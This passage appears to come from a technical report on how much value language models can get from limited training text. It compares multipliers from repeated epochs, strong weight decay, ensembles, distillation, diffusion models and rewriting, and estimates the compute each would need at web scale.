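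If a model reads 20 tokens per parameter in total, the formula gives a half-value point of 5.5 epochs. One epoch counts in full and the other 4.5 count half, so m is about 3.3. Qin and colleagues count only unique tokens. A model with 20 unique tokens per parameter reads more in total with every epoch, so its half-value point is later, at 9.5 epochs, where m is 5.3.

The two studies agree quite well where they overlap. For a model with 361 million parameters, 20 unique tokens per parameter and 9.5 epochs, Qin and colleagues' formula gives an m of 5.0 and Chai and Xiong's gives 5.3, while the older law gives 7.5. At 100 billion parameters, the two studies' estimates differ (1.5 and 5.3) only because Qin and colleagues' formula keeps falling with scale while Chai and Xiong's stays level.

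The half-value point may not stay level as models grow. Chai and Xiong also measured how much repetition raises the loss compared with the same amount of fresh text, and found an increase of about 0.02 × z^1.07 bits per byte, where z = R × N/U. For a fixed number of epochs and a fixed amount of text per parameter, this increase should hardly depend on model size. But a larger run sits on a flatter part of the loss curve, where the same increase in loss corresponds to a larger amount of text. The half-value point should therefore come earlier for larger models.

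The half-value point did not fall as models grew in these experiments, probably because of the embeddings, the part of a model that stores a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. The N in the formula for the repetition penalty includes embeddings, while the N in the half-value formula leaves them out. Embeddings made up 53% of the smallest model but only 15% of the largest. According to the formulas, this difference lowered the penalty by about 47% between the two models, while the flattening of the curve reduced the gain from fresh text by about 40%, so the two effects roughly cancelled. Beyond 361 million parameters, the embeddings' share is already too small to fall much further, so the flattening should outweigh the drop in the penalty. Extrapolating the penalty formula to 100 billion parameters lowers the half-value point from 9.5 epochs to about 4.5, and the value of m at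 that point from 5.3 to 2.8.

### The estimates at 100 billion parameters

The next table extends every law to a model with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion unique tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. It gives the best number of epochs for the penalty laws. The last two rows give the half-value point, which is not a maximum.

| Law | Epochs | m |
|---|---|---|
| Constant ceiling, R* = 15.4 | no limit | 16.4 |
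| Ceiling that falls with scale | no limit | 1.5 |
| One-constant penalty, usual weight decay | 5 | 2.5 |
| Four-constant penalty, usual weight decay | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| One-constant penalty, strong weight decay | 5 | 2.7 |
| Four-constant penalty, strong weight decay | 13 | 8 |
| Half-value formula, no effect of size | 9.5 | 5.3 |
| Half-value point from the cost formula | 4.5 | 2.8 |

The four penalty rows come from one set of experiments, yet their values range from 1.2 to 8. Exponents fitted to models of up to a billion parameters are too uncertain to predict what happens at a hundred times that size. In the rows for strong weight decay, m also compares repetition with a weaker baseline, a single pass under the same strong weight decay.

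The 8.7-billion-parameter model from 2023 offers a partial check, since it is about 14 times larger than anything Qin and colleagues trained. Its four passes over 44 billion tokens were worth 3.3 times the corpus on the borrowed loss curve and 3.6 times on the one that Lovelace and colleagues refitted. The falling ceiling predicts 2.7 times. The observed gap in loss was about 0.011. The one-constant penalty with the usual weight decay comes close, predicting an extra loss of 0.014, while the four-constant version predicts 0.038. These comparisons are rough because the studies used different data and tokenizers.

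A single run isn't conclusive, but it is evidence against the lowest values in the table. It provides little evidence about the highest, because ceilings of 16 and 5 imply similar results after four epochs. For a model of 100 billion parameters trained in the usual way, an m of 2 to 3 seems the most reasonable guess. A constant ceiling of 16 looks unlikely, since every later study found that the value of repeats depends on the model, the corpus or the recipe.

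### Why do the studies disagree about tokens per parameter?

Qin and colleagues find that repeated tokens lose value as a model gets more text per parameter, while Chai and Xiong find that they gain value. For a model with 361 million parameters that is trained for eight epochs and reads 5 tokens per parameter in total, a repeated token is worth 0.85 of a fresh one in Qin and colleagues' fit, but zero or less in Chai and Xiong's measurements. At 300 tokens per parameter, the fit gives 0.46 and the measurements give about 0.65.

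Their different ways of counting tokens can't explain this. For a fixed number of epochs, unique tokens per parameter and total tokens per parameter rise together, so any trend with one also appears with the other.

Weight decay probably explains the gap at the low end. A model with little unique text per parameter can easily memorize it. Chai and Xiong used no weight decay, and their small-budget runs got much worse with repetition. Qin and colleagues tuned weight decay for repeated training, going as high as 1.6, sixteen times the usual value in Lovelace and colleagues' runs. When overfitting is mostly under control, a model short of text can gain a lot from another pass.

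At large budgets, overfitting matters less and the measurement method matters more. Qin and colleagues infer their estimates from a fitted law, the approach that hid the upward trend when Chai and Xiong tried it. The direct measurements are therefore better evidence here, though only for a training recipe without weight decay.

The studies also seem to conflict over whether larger models tolerate less repetition, and here the answer depends on what the experimenter holds fixed. Chai and Xiong tried three designs:

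- **Fixed unique text.** On the same billion tokens, the best number of epochs fell from 15 for a model of 127 million parameters to fewer than 4 for one of 2 billion.
- **Fixed unique text per parameter.** With 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, the best number stayed near 4 from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters.
- **Fixed total text per parameter.** With 20 tokens per parameter and half of them drawn from text repeated eight times, the extra loss on web text was a third smaller at 1.2 billion parameters than at 45 million.

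The quantity z accounts for all three. It grows with the model when the amount of unique text is fixed. When the text grows in proportion to the model, z falls slightly, along with the share of embeddings.

Experiments that hold the unique text fixed are also a problem for Qin and colleagues' law. Their ceiling barely depends on model size N, so the law predicts that a large and a small model can get about the same multiple out of one corpus. But Chai and Xiong's larger models clearly got less from heavy repetition, and Lovelace and colleagues found that larger models overfit faster. Tuned weight decay might remove much of that difference, but neither study tested this.

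Once public text runs out, the amount of unique text will stay fixed while models keep growing, as in the first of these designs. Before then, many developers will be training small models on hundreds of tokens per parameter. In that range, Qin and colleagues' law allows little useful repetition, while Chai and Xiong's measurements support ten epochs or more.

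## How large are the multipliers measured for better training recipes?

In the best-controlled experiments, better training recipes get as much from a small web corpus as a reference recipe that already repeats its data would get from two to four times as much text. Published multipliers go as high as 17.5, mostly because they are measured against weaker reference recipes.

### Stronger weight decay

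Kim and colleagues asked how good a model a developer could train with 200 million tokens of web text and unlimited compute. For the reference recipe, they tuned the number of epochs and the learning rate separately for each model size. Eight epochs worked best for models of 150 and 300 million parameters, and four for models of 600 million and 1.4 billion. Using more epochs or more parameters led to overfitting. The model with 1.4 billion parameters ended with a higher loss than the one with 600 million, and a tenfold increase in size lowered the loss by less than 0.1.

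The first improvement was to raise the weight decay, which most developers set to 0.1, a value that goes back to GPT-3. Kim and colleagues searched for combinations of weight decay, learning rate and epochs where changing any of the three in either direction made the model worse. The best weight decay was 0.8 for the smallest model and 3.2, about 30 times the usual value, for the two largest. With these settings, 8 to 16 passes over the text were useful, and the loss fell steadily as the models got larger. It was still falling at 1.4 billion parameters, which is 140 times the optimal size for 200 million tokens under the Chinchilla fit.

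The losses of the four models fit a simple curve, with N in billions of parameters:

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

The multiplier of 2.29 is based on a loss of 3.43, extrapolated to unlimited model size. On the same curve, the largest trained model's loss is only about 0.04 higher, so the extrapolation adds little to the measured multiplier of 2.09.

### Ensembles

The larger multipliers come from training several models on the same text and combining their predictions. Kim and colleagues trained up to five copies of each model with different random seeds, so each copy started from different parameters and saw the text in a different order. To predict the next token, they averaged the copies' logits, the scores a model gives each possible token before converting them into probabilities.

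Three copies of a 300-million-parameter model, trained with different seeds and averaged together, did better than the projected limit for a single model of any size. With unlimited copies, the projected loss was 3.34, compared with 3.43 for a single model of unlimited size. One explanation comes from theoretical work by Allen-Zhu and Li. If several features of a text can each predict the next token, a single model tends to learn only one of them. Copies with different seeds learn different features, so their average draws on all of them.

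The best settings for an ensemble differ from those for its individual members. When Kim and colleagues trained each copy for about twice as many epochs with half the weight decay, the copies overfitted slightly and were individually worse, but the projected limit of the 300-million-parameter ensemble's loss fell from 3.34 to 3.27. Averaging the copies' predictions partly cancels the mistakes that differ between them.

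The researchers extrapolated twice to get their headline multiplier of 5.17. For each of four model sizes, they fitted a curve to the ensemble's loss as the number of copies grew and took its limit. They then fitted a second curve through the four limits to estimate the loss with infinitely large copies, which came to 3.17. Their best trained ensemble, five models of 1.4 billion parameters, had a multiplier of 3.75. That figure is better for forecasting because it is based on a loss that real models reached, and the reference recipe was strong.

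Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. At every size, the projected limit for ensembles was equivalent to having more than five times as much text.

The researchers also checked whether the lower loss made the models more capable. They ran all benchmarks at the end of the project so that the scores could not influence the choice of recipe. On three sets of simple science and common-sense questions, the best ensemble outperformed the best model trained without the stronger weight decay by an average of 9%.

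### Distilling an ensemble into one small model

An ensemble of eight models needs eight times as much compute to answer a question as one of its members. Distillation avoids most of that extra compute by training a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text without any prompt, mixed that text with the original 200 million tokens, and trained a new 300-million-parameter model on the mixture.

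The best single model of that size had a loss of 3.57, and the ensemble had 3.32. The student reached 3.36, so it kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement at an eighth of the size. With the rounded reference curve from the worked example (E = 1.9, β = 0.235), the student's multiplier is about 2.7 and the ensemble's is about 3.1.

This multiplier can be applied to human text because the teacher was trained only on the same 200 million tokens, so the text it generated added no outside knowledge. Even a single 300-million-parameter teacher helped. A student of the same size, trained on a mix of real text and the teacher's output, reached a loss of about 3.43, the limit that Kim and colleagues had projected for a single model of any size.

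The teacher's output contains no information that was not already in the text. Kim and colleagues suggest that distillation still helps because the student's fresh random start makes it behave like another member of an ensemble, so that distillation combines two models in one. Researchers have found that models can get worse when they train on the output of other models, but Kim and colleagues avoided this by keeping the real text in the mixture.

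### The 17.5 for mathematics

Unlike the 3.75 and 5.17, the 17.5 for further training on mathematics comes from benchmark scores and an untuned reference. It also depends mostly on one test. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the eight copies of Llama trained on 4 billion tokens scored 53.0%, and the single copy trained on 73 billion scored 49.5%. On the other two benchmarks, the eight copies led by only 0.1 and 0.5 percentage points.

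Stronger weight decay, which gave the first twofold gain on web text, did not help here. Llama had already been trained on a huge amount of text before it was trained on the mathematics, so overfitting was probably less of a problem. The abstract of the conference version by Kim and colleagues keeps the 5.17 figure but no longer includes the 17.5.

### Ten times on 100 million tokens

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) is an open contest to train a language model on 100 million tokens of web text and reach the lowest loss on held-out text. Contestants in the unlimited track can use up to 64 of Nvidia's H100 chips for a week, about 100,000 times the compute of a single pass with a small model.

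The first entry, in late February 2026, was a 2.7-billion-parameter model with a weight decay of 1.6, following Kim and colleagues. It reached a loss of 3.402, and by 19 March the record had fallen to 3.045. Q Labs announced in a post that this was a tenfold gain in data efficiency, because a "standard LM baseline" would need a billion tokens to do as well.

The winning entry was an ensemble of models with 1.8 billion parameters each and 18 billion in total, or 180 parameters for every token of text. Contestants had added two main techniques to the methods of Kim and colleagues. Each new member of the ensemble learned from the previous member as well as from the text, which lowered the loss from 3.166 to 3.126. The models also ran some of their middle layers several times for each prediction, which adds processing steps without adding parameters.

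*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) describes how Q Labs calculates its multipliers. The reference recipe is nanochat, an open-source project for training small language models. Q Labs trained nanochat models of three sizes on amounts of text from 100 million to 2 billion tokens and kept the lowest loss for each amount. It then draws straight lines between these points to estimate how many tokens nanochat would need to match a contest entry's loss. At a billion tokens, nanochat's loss was 3.0462, almost exactly the record of 19 March, so the tenfold figure does not depend on extrapolation.

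### How much of the tenfold gain is new?

The Q Labs contest page describes the nanochat baseline as a single-epoch run, so Slowrun's multiplier includes the gain from repeating data that the text stock S already counts.

The published losses show how much ordinary training contributes. The table lists the multipliers for several of them, calculated from the nanochat curve. All the runs used the same amount of text.

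| Run on 100 million tokens | Loss | m |
|---|---|---|
| Q Labs' single model, one epoch | 3.802 | 2.3 |
| Q Labs' single model, four epochs | 3.365 | 4.0 |
| First contest entry, February | 3.402 | 3.9 |
| First ensemble of eight, February | 3.264 | 5.2 |
| Best entry within one hour, April | 3.195 | 6.1 |
| Record ensemble, 19 March | 3.045 | 10.1 |
| Record ensemble, 23 April | 3.001 | 12.1 |

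After only one pass over the corpus, Q Labs' model performed as well as nanochat would with 2.3 times as much text. Part of this gain comes from a better and larger model, but nanochat also does unusually badly with so little text. Its loss falls from 4.73 to 3.88 when the corpus grows from 100 to 200 million tokens, but growing from one to two billion lowers it by only 0.15. A recipe that suits a billion tokens may make too few parameter updates when it reads 100 million tokens once.

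Training Q Labs' model for four ordinary epochs raises the multiplier to 4.0, so the record of 19 March is worth about 2.5 times as much text as four epochs of a good single model. Four epochs with nanochat would probably give a similar answer. The laws for repeated text suggest that four passes are worth three to four times the corpus, in which case the better methods would account for a factor of 2.5 to 3.3.

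This correction removes most of the apparent conflict between Slowrun and Kim and colleagues' experiments. Kim and colleagues' ensemble was worth 3.75 times as much text as a recipe with repetition, and the Slowrun ensemble was worth about three times as much. These similar gains are better evidence together than either result alone because the two groups used different models and different web text.

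The best one-hour entry in the table reached a multiplier of 6.1 with a single network, so ensembles are not responsible for the whole gain. It came after two months of small changes to the architecture, the weight decay and the order of the documents. Its final parameters were an average of several versions saved during training, which adds no computation when the model is in use.

### Records after March

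Contestants lowered the unlimited record to 3.024 on 31 March and 3.001 on 23 April. In June, Mandal and colleagues reported 2.987, which corresponds to a multiplier of 12.9.

Their method, q0, gets many ensemble members from each training run. The learning rate starts high, falls over two epochs, then jumps back up, and this cycle repeats dozens of times. A low rate lets the model settle on a good solution, which the researchers save, and the jump pushes the model toward a different one. From the ninth cycle on, the model also learns from the most recently saved version. Finally, the researchers use about 132,000 tokens held out of training to set each saved version's weight in the average.

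With 256 epochs in total, q0 reached a loss of 3.003 and a multiplier of 12. Eight separately trained models with the same number of epochs had a multiplier of 10. When q0 did not learn from the previous version, its loss was 3.028, or a multiplier of about 10.8 on the nanochat curve. Going from 256 to 960 epochs raised the multiplier only from 12 to 12.9, so the gains were already slowing.

The last digits of the 12.9 multiplier are unreliable because the nanochat reference curve is uneven. Nanochat's loss should fall in gradually shrinking steps, but between 1.2 and 2 billion tokens, each additional 200 million lowers it by 0.036, 0.020, 0.034 and 0.021 in turn. An error of 0.01 in the curve would change the multiplier by about 0.5. Mandal and colleagues say that repeated runs of their own method differed by about 0.001, which hardly matters.

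Mandal and colleagues also report a multiplier of 16 based on the average score on three benchmarks, but this figure is much less certain. The standard error on each benchmark is 0.010 to 0.013. If the three errors are independent, changing the average by one standard error in either direction gives a multiplier between about 13 and 18. The reference scores are also noisy, and nanochat's average was slightly lower with 1.2 billion tokens than with one billion. On one benchmark, the model with 960 epochs scored lower than the one with 256, despite having a lower loss.

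Contest results may also overstate the improvement, because contestants keep the changes that lower the loss on one fixed validation set, and some of the gain may be specific to that set. The higher benchmark scores suggest that most of the gain is real.

### Diffusion models

A masked diffusion language model learns to fill in gaps in text, whereas an ordinary language model predicts text from left to right. Training hides a random share of the tokens, and the model predicts them from the remaining tokens on both sides. The hidden tokens change on every pass, so each pass over the same text gives the model a new prediction task.

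Ni et al. and Prabhudesai et al. both reported in 2025 that diffusion models do better than ordinary autoregressive models when training repeats a limited amount of text. Switching to diffusion could therefore give a large multiplier, although both groups used the usual weight decay of 0.1, with which autoregressive models overfit badly.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, repeated the comparison with stronger weight decay. They trained both kinds of model on 100 million tokens of web text at three sizes. For the ordinary models, they tuned the number of epochs, and in the runs with strong weight decay they also tuned the decay and the learning rate. These are the losses for models of 257 million parameters:

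| Model | Usual weight decay | Strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Diffusion | 3.60 | 3.48 |

With the usual weight decay, the diffusion model was clearly better, as the 2025 papers had found. Strong weight decay lowered the ordinary model's loss by 0.46 but the diffusion model's by only 0.12. The two kinds of model were also close at the other two sizes, 140 and 664 million parameters. The most likely explanation is that hiding random tokens prevents memorization much as weight decay does, so a diffusion model has less to gain from stronger weight decay.

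These results do not prove that ordinary models are better. The loss for a diffusion model is only an upper limit on its true prediction error, which could be lower than 3.48. Xu and colleagues also took the diffusion model's weight decay from the ordinary model and left its other settings at the values from the earlier work, so a fully tuned diffusion model might still outperform the ordinary one. However, the comparison favored the diffusion models by using their best loss at any point in training but the ordinary models' final loss.

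Xu and colleagues cite a similar result from Gao and colleagues (2025), in which an ordinary model with 600 million parameters became competitive with diffusion models when it had either stronger regularization or randomly masked inputs. The large advantage of diffusion models therefore seems to have come mainly from comparing them with a weak baseline. Against a well-regularized ordinary model, their multiplier appears to be close to one, although the losses are not exactly comparable.

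### Masked inputs for ordinary models

Hiding tokens may still help ordinary models that are already trained with strong weight decay. Xu and colleagues tested this by training a model on two versions of each text, one intact and one with random tokens hidden. The model predicted the next token from left to right in both versions, and the researchers added a weighted loss from the second version to the loss from the first. After training, the model is used in the same way as an ordinary one.

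With 100 million tokens of web text, the method lowered the loss at all five model sizes and with every random seed. The reduction grew from 0.006 for a 72-million-parameter model to 0.03 for a 1.4-billion-parameter model, whose loss fell from 3.347 to 3.317. The method also worked for code without new tuning.

To convert the gain into a multiplier, Xu and colleagues needed a reference curve for strongly regularized models. They found that the Chinchilla law fits such models badly. It adds separate terms for parameters and data, so it predicts that extra text lowers the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. In their experiments, large models gained more. They proposed a law in which the two limits interact:

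L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

The constant ρ controls how sharply the model changes from being limited by its size to being limited by its text. The researchers fitted the law to runs with 100 to 300 million tokens and used it to predict the losses at 400 million. The typical error was 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the Chinchilla law. The new law also fitted the data from Kim and colleagues better than the alternatives.

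For infinitely large models, this curve gives a multiplier of 1.28 to 1.34 for masked inputs at 200 to 400 million tokens, on top of strong weight decay and repetition. This multiplier is an extrapolation. To calculate the two limits, Xu and colleagues used their new law for the reference models but a separate curve in model size for the models with masked inputs, so some of the difference between the limits may come from the formulas.

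The gain appears smaller when calculated from the measured losses. On the same reference curve, the drop in loss from 3.347 to 3.317 at 100 million tokens is equivalent to training on only about 8% more text. This conversion is rough because the curve describes infinitely large models, but the multiplier of 1.3 clearly depends on the gain continuing to grow beyond 1.4 billion parameters.

The benchmark results add little support. The largest improvement was on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where masking inputs raised the score from 45%, which is worse than guessing, to 55%. The next largest gain, 2.2 percentage points on science questions, was about as large as the statistical uncertainty in the difference.

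### Rewriting text with a model

Developers can also train on documents that a language model has rewritten. According to Xu and colleagues, Kim and co-authors (2026) lowered the loss on ordinary web text by generating more rewritten versions of the documents. Kim's team notes that the training data for some of the strongest open models has included rewritten text.

Claims about rewriting often describe a speed-up, such as a model reaching the same quality after a third of the training tokens. A speed-up alone doesn't give a data multiplier, because it counts the tokens the model read, not the amount of human text used to produce them.

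Suppose an ordinary recipe needs 300 billion tokens of fresh web text to reach a certain loss, and a model trained on rewritten text gets there after 100 billion. Training is three times faster. The multiplier depends on where those 100 billion tokens came from:

- If the developer rewrote 100 billion tokens of human text once, and the new versions are about as long as the originals, m is 3.
- If the developer rewrote 25 billion tokens in four different ways, m is 12.
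- If the rewriting condensed 200 billion tokens to half their length, m is 1.5.

A speed-up therefore equals a data multiplier only when each training token corresponds to one distinct token of human text. Even then, the multiplier is relative to a single pass. In the case with m = 12, the ordinary recipe could have used the same 25 billion tokens four times. Four passes are about as effective as one pass over a corpus 3.5 times as large, so rewriting would improve on repetition by a factor of only about 3.4.

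The count of unique tokens also leaves out the rewriter's own training text, which can supply facts that the source documents lack. This helps a developer with a small corpus. But once a developer has used all public text, the rewriter will have been trained on the same text as the new model, so it can't add facts from other human text. The distillation experiment with 200 million tokens tests that situation better, because teacher and student shared one corpus. Its multiplier of about 2.7 suggests that generated text can still help.

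Tuning may reduce the advantage of rewriting, as it did for diffusion. Kim and colleagues reviewed recent work on data efficiency, including rewriting and diffusion, and found that most papers had not chosen the best number of epochs and none had tuned regularization. Until someone compares training on rewritten text with training a well-regularized model on repeated originals, a speed-up from rewriting is weak evidence of how long public text will last. The fitted ceiling for paraphrases also falls quickly as models grow, which is another reason for caution.

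### The multipliers side by side

In the table, "measured" means that trained models reached the loss or score, and "extrapolated" means that the loss or score is the limit of a fitted curve. A row's multiplier can be applied directly to S only if the reference recipe repeats its text. For the other rows, the gain from repetition has to be removed first.

| Method | Unique tokens | Reference recipe | m | Basis |
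|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay, one 1.4-billion-parameter model | 200 million | Tuned repetition and model size | 2.09 | Measured |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited size | 200 million | Tuned repetition and model size | 2.29 | Extrapolated |
| Ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models | 200 million | Tuned repetition and model size | 3.75 | Measured |
| Ensemble, unlimited size and number | 200 million | Tuned repetition and model size | 5.17 | Extrapolated |
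| Ensemble distilled into 300 million parameters | 200 million | Tuned repetition and model size | About 2.7 | Measured loss, approximate curve |
| Eight copies of Llama 3.2 3B, mathematics | 4 billion | One untuned copy trained on 73 billion tokens | 17.5 | Measured, benchmark scores |
| Slowrun ensemble, March 2026 | 100 million | nanochat, single pass | 10 | Measured |
| q0, 960 epochs | 100 million | nanochat, single pass | 12.9 | Measured |
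| Diffusion model | 100 million | Repetition with strong weight decay | About 1 | Measured, losses not exactly comparable |
| Masked inputs | 200–400 million | Repetition with strong weight decay | 1.28–1.34 | Extrapolated |

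## Do these multipliers hold for trillions of tokens, and what compute do they need?

The best-controlled multipliers come from corpora of at most 1.6 billion tokens, whereas the exhaustion forecast implies about 100 trillion tokens of good public text. Kim and colleagues measured their multiplier of 3.75 at 200 million tokens. The forecast's corpus is 500,000 times larger, and the existing experiments are too small to show whether a multiplier holds at that scale. Compute is a more definite obstacle, because the recipe behind the 3.75, scaled up in proportion, would need almost 700 times as much compute as the forecast projects for the largest training run at the exhaustion date.

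### When is a multiplier constant?

Suppose the reference recipe and the new method both follow the curve E + B/U^β, with the same E and β but different coefficients, B_ref and B_new. The new method's loss on U tokens equals the reference's loss on mU tokens when

B_ref/(mU)^β = B_new/U^β

U cancels, which leaves

m = (B_ref/B_new)^(1/β)

The multiplier is then the same for every corpus. Kim and colleagues also give this condition, using A and α in place of B and β, but they print the ratio inverted. Under their own definition of data efficiency, the reference's coefficient should be the numerator.

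If the exponents differ, m changes with the size of the corpus:

m is proportional to U^(β_new/β_ref − 1)

The table starts from an m of 3.75 at 200 million tokens and a reference exponent of 0.235.

| New method's exponent | m at 1.6 billion tokens | m at 100 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.245 | 4.1 | 6.6 |
| 0.240 | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| 0.235 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 0.230 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| 0.225 | 3.4 | 2.1 |
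| 0.211 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

A difference of 0.005 in the exponent has little effect within the tested range, but it changes the multiplier at web scale by a quarter to a third. A difference of 0.024 eliminates the gain.

A difference in the floor, E, changes m even more. On the rounded curve from the worked example, the reference recipe would be only 0.085 above E at 100 trillion tokens. The floors that Kim and colleagues fitted for their three recipes differ by up to 0.07. If the new method's floor were 0.07 lower than the reference's, no amount of text would let the reference match the new method, and m would be infinite. If it were 0.07 higher, m would be about 0.15, and the new method would need more text than the reference to reach the same loss.

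In theory, floors should be equal because any good recipe, given unlimited text and compute, should reach the entropy of text, the part that nobody can predict. Kim and colleagues make this argument for E but have no similar one for the exponents, so those have to be measured.

### The evidence on larger corpora

Kim and colleagues fitted a curve for each of their three recipes, using four corpus sizes from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens. They expect the multipliers to persist because the exponents all fell between 0.23 and 0.24. They call the analysis preliminary and expect the fits to be noisy. Each curve has three constants and only four points, so almost any smooth trend would fit well.

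The noise is large enough to hide a serious decline in the multiplier. If the true exponent were 0.223 for ensembles and 0.235 for the reference, the projected multiplier of 5.17 would halve by 100 trillion tokens, but at 1.6 billion tokens the ensemble's loss would be only about 0.02 higher than with equal exponents. Kim and colleagues saw differences that large between random seeds in their simpler projection.

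Their set-up also makes the result for the largest corpus the least reliable. At 200 million tokens, their biggest model had seven parameters for every unique token and was close to its projected limit. At 1.6 billion tokens it had fewer than one, so the projected loss depends much more on extrapolation. The reference recipe may also be too weak at that size. Its best model had 600 million parameters at all four corpus sizes, although more text should support a larger model. The 1.4-billion-parameter model came within about 0.02 of it but had an unusual shape, with 16 layers to the smaller model's 24. A better-shaped large model might lower the multiplier at 1.6 billion tokens, though Kim and colleagues expect it would help their other recipes too.

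Xu and colleagues fitted a curve for strongly regularized models on web text from the same collection and got very different constants from Kim and colleagues, with an exponent of 0.125 and a floor of 0.31. Both curves fall by about 0.23 between 200 and 400 million tokens. From 200 million to 100 trillion tokens, however, Kim and colleagues' curve falls by about 1.5 and Xu and colleagues' by 2.2. A floor of 0.31 is hard to believe, since Qin and colleagues put E at 1.35 in their single-pass fit, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 1.6. But both curves describe the small corpora well, so a good fit to those corpora is weak evidence about the web.

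Two studies from 2026 used more text. In one, Lovelace and colleagues found that strong weight decay reduces overfitting in runs with up to 6 billion unique tokens. In the simplest version of their law, corpus size has no separate effect on the overfitting penalty, so strong weight decay should keep helping oversized models as corpora grow. This is the best evidence that the first twofold gain isn't limited to corpora of 200 million tokens, although a smaller overfitting penalty is not itself a data multiplier.

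Qin and colleagues went up to 30 billion tokens and also tuned weight decay, and their results suggest the opposite. In their fit, repeated passes can add the equivalent of about 20 times the corpus when it has 200 million tokens, but only about a tenth of it when it has 100 trillion. Strong weight decay works partly by making more passes useful, so it would help less if extra passes became worthless. They tested how well their law extrapolates by fitting it to models with 14 and 30 million parameters and predicting the losses of models up to 20 times larger. The typical error was about 8% of the loss, which is far too large to determine how much a repeated token is worth at web scale.

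None of these larger experiments included ensembles, so the evidence for the 3.75 multiplier extends only to 200 million tokens, and for the projected ensemble limit only to 1.6 billion. Assuming a constant multiplier seems reasonable up to roughly ten times more tokens. At 100 trillion tokens, the data are consistent with anything from no gain to nearly twice the measured gain.

### The price in compute

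A convenient unit of compute is one compute-optimal pass over the corpus. For 200 million tokens, this means training a 10-million-parameter model on each token once, which takes 6 × 10 million × 200 million, or 1.2e16 FLOP.

The single model with strong weight decay had 1.4 billion parameters, 140 times the compute-optimal number, and made eight passes. It therefore used 140 × 8, or about 1,100, units of compute to reach a multiplier of 2.09. If the five models in the ensemble each made 16 passes, following Kim and colleagues' rule of doubling the epochs for ensemble members, the ensemble used 5 × 140 × 16, or about 11,000, units to reach its multiplier of 3.75.

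The reference recipe also takes a lot of compute. Its best model had 600 million parameters and was trained for four passes over its data, which comes to 240 units. The single model used less than five times that much compute, and the ensemble used 47 times as much.

A compute-optimal pass over 100 trillion tokens uses a model with 5 trillion parameters and takes 3e27 FLOP. The training run forecast for the exhaustion date takes 5e28 FLOP, about 16 times as much, which is enough for four passes with a model of 20 trillion parameters. The table scales each recipe to 100 trillion tokens, keeping the same number of parameters per unique token, passes and ensemble members. The last column shows how long it would take compute to grow from 5e28 FLOP to each recipe's requirement if it grew by a factor of four a year, the rate that Kim and colleagues assume.

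| Recipe at 200 million tokens | m | Cost in units | FLOP at 100 trillion tokens | Years after the exhaustion date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, 600 million parameters | 1 | 240 | 7e29 | 1.9 |
| Strong weight decay, 600 million | About 1.8 | 480 | 1.4e30 | 2.4 |
| Strong weight decay, 1.4 billion | 2.09 | 1,120 | 3.4e30 | 3.0 |
| Three models of 300 million | At least 2.3 | 1,440 | 4.3e30 | 3.2 |
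| Four models of 300 million | About 2.7 | 3,840 | 1.2e31 | 3.9 |
| Five models of 1.4 billion | 3.75 | 11,200 | 3.4e31 | 4.7 |
| Eight models of 300 million, distilled into one | About 2.7 | 13,200 | 4e31 | 4.8 |

The approximate multipliers come from the rounded reference curve. The compute figures for the four-model ensemble and the distillation assume 32 passes for each ensemble member, following the same doubling rule. The distillation row also includes the compute for generating 10 billion tokens of text, at two FLOP per parameter per token. No row includes the many trial runs that Kim and colleagues needed to find good settings.

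The first part of the gain takes by far the least compute. Strong weight decay on a 600-million-parameter model uses twice as much compute as the reference and is worth about 1.8 times as much text. Raising the multiplier from 1.8 to 3.75 takes another 23 times as much compute. Distillation doesn't reduce training compute. The student trained on 33 billion tokens, most of them generated by its teachers, and its training alone took 5,000 units of compute. An ensemble of four models reaches about the same loss with less than a third of the total compute.

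If compute grows fourfold each year, the gap would close in three years for the single large model and 4.7 years for the five-model ensemble. If public text runs out in 2028, developers would have enough compute for these recipes around 2031 and 2033. Epoch AI's newer growth rate of five times a year would shorten the waits to 2.6 and 4.0 years. Growth of three times a year would lengthen them to 3.8 and 5.9 years. A slowdown is quite possible because developers can't keep making their training runs longer.

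Model size is a difficulty as well as compute. At seven parameters per token, a model for 100 trillion tokens would have 700 trillion parameters, compared with one trillion in Microsoft's model from 2026, and the best ensemble would need five such models. The models in an ensemble can at least train in separate data centres, because they don't exchange anything until they make predictions.

### Would a cheaper version keep part of the gain?

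At the exhaustion date itself, developers would have enough compute to get only a small part of this gain. The forecast's training run has the same proportions as the 8.7-billion-parameter model that Muennighoff and colleagues trained in 2023, with five unique tokens per parameter and four passes over the data. Those four passes were worth about as much as 3.3 times the unique text. A method that only prevents overfitting could at best raise that to the full four times, a multiplier of 1.2 over ordinary repetition. If repetition works less well at web scale, and four passes are worth only two to three times the text, the upper limit rises to between 1.3 and 2.

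The experiments with smaller models also suggest that a modestly oversized model gains little. On Kim and colleagues' fitted curve, a strongly regularized model with 150 million parameters, 15 times the compute-optimal size, has a loss of 3.78, slightly worse than the reference's 3.75. Even combining an unlimited number of models that size would not match the projected limit for a single large model. Masked inputs show the same pattern. They require a second forward pass for every batch, and Xu and colleagues measured a gain of only 0.006 for a model 14 times the compute-optimal size. The model in the forecast's run is only four times the compute-optimal size.

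Researchers also haven't found a substitute for separately trained models that takes much less compute to train. Kim and colleagues tried training ten models jointly, as parts of one network, and the loss improved by only 0.02 over a single model. They also averaged the parameters of separately trained models to produce a single model of the same size. When the models had been trained from scratch, the averaged model scored close to chance on benchmarks. Averaging did work for the copies of Llama that they trained further on mathematics. The average of eight copies scored 41.3%, slightly more than the ensemble's 40.6%. Those copies had all started from the same trained model, so their parameters were probably similar enough to average. Running the averaged model takes less compute than running the ensemble, but the developer still has to train all eight copies.

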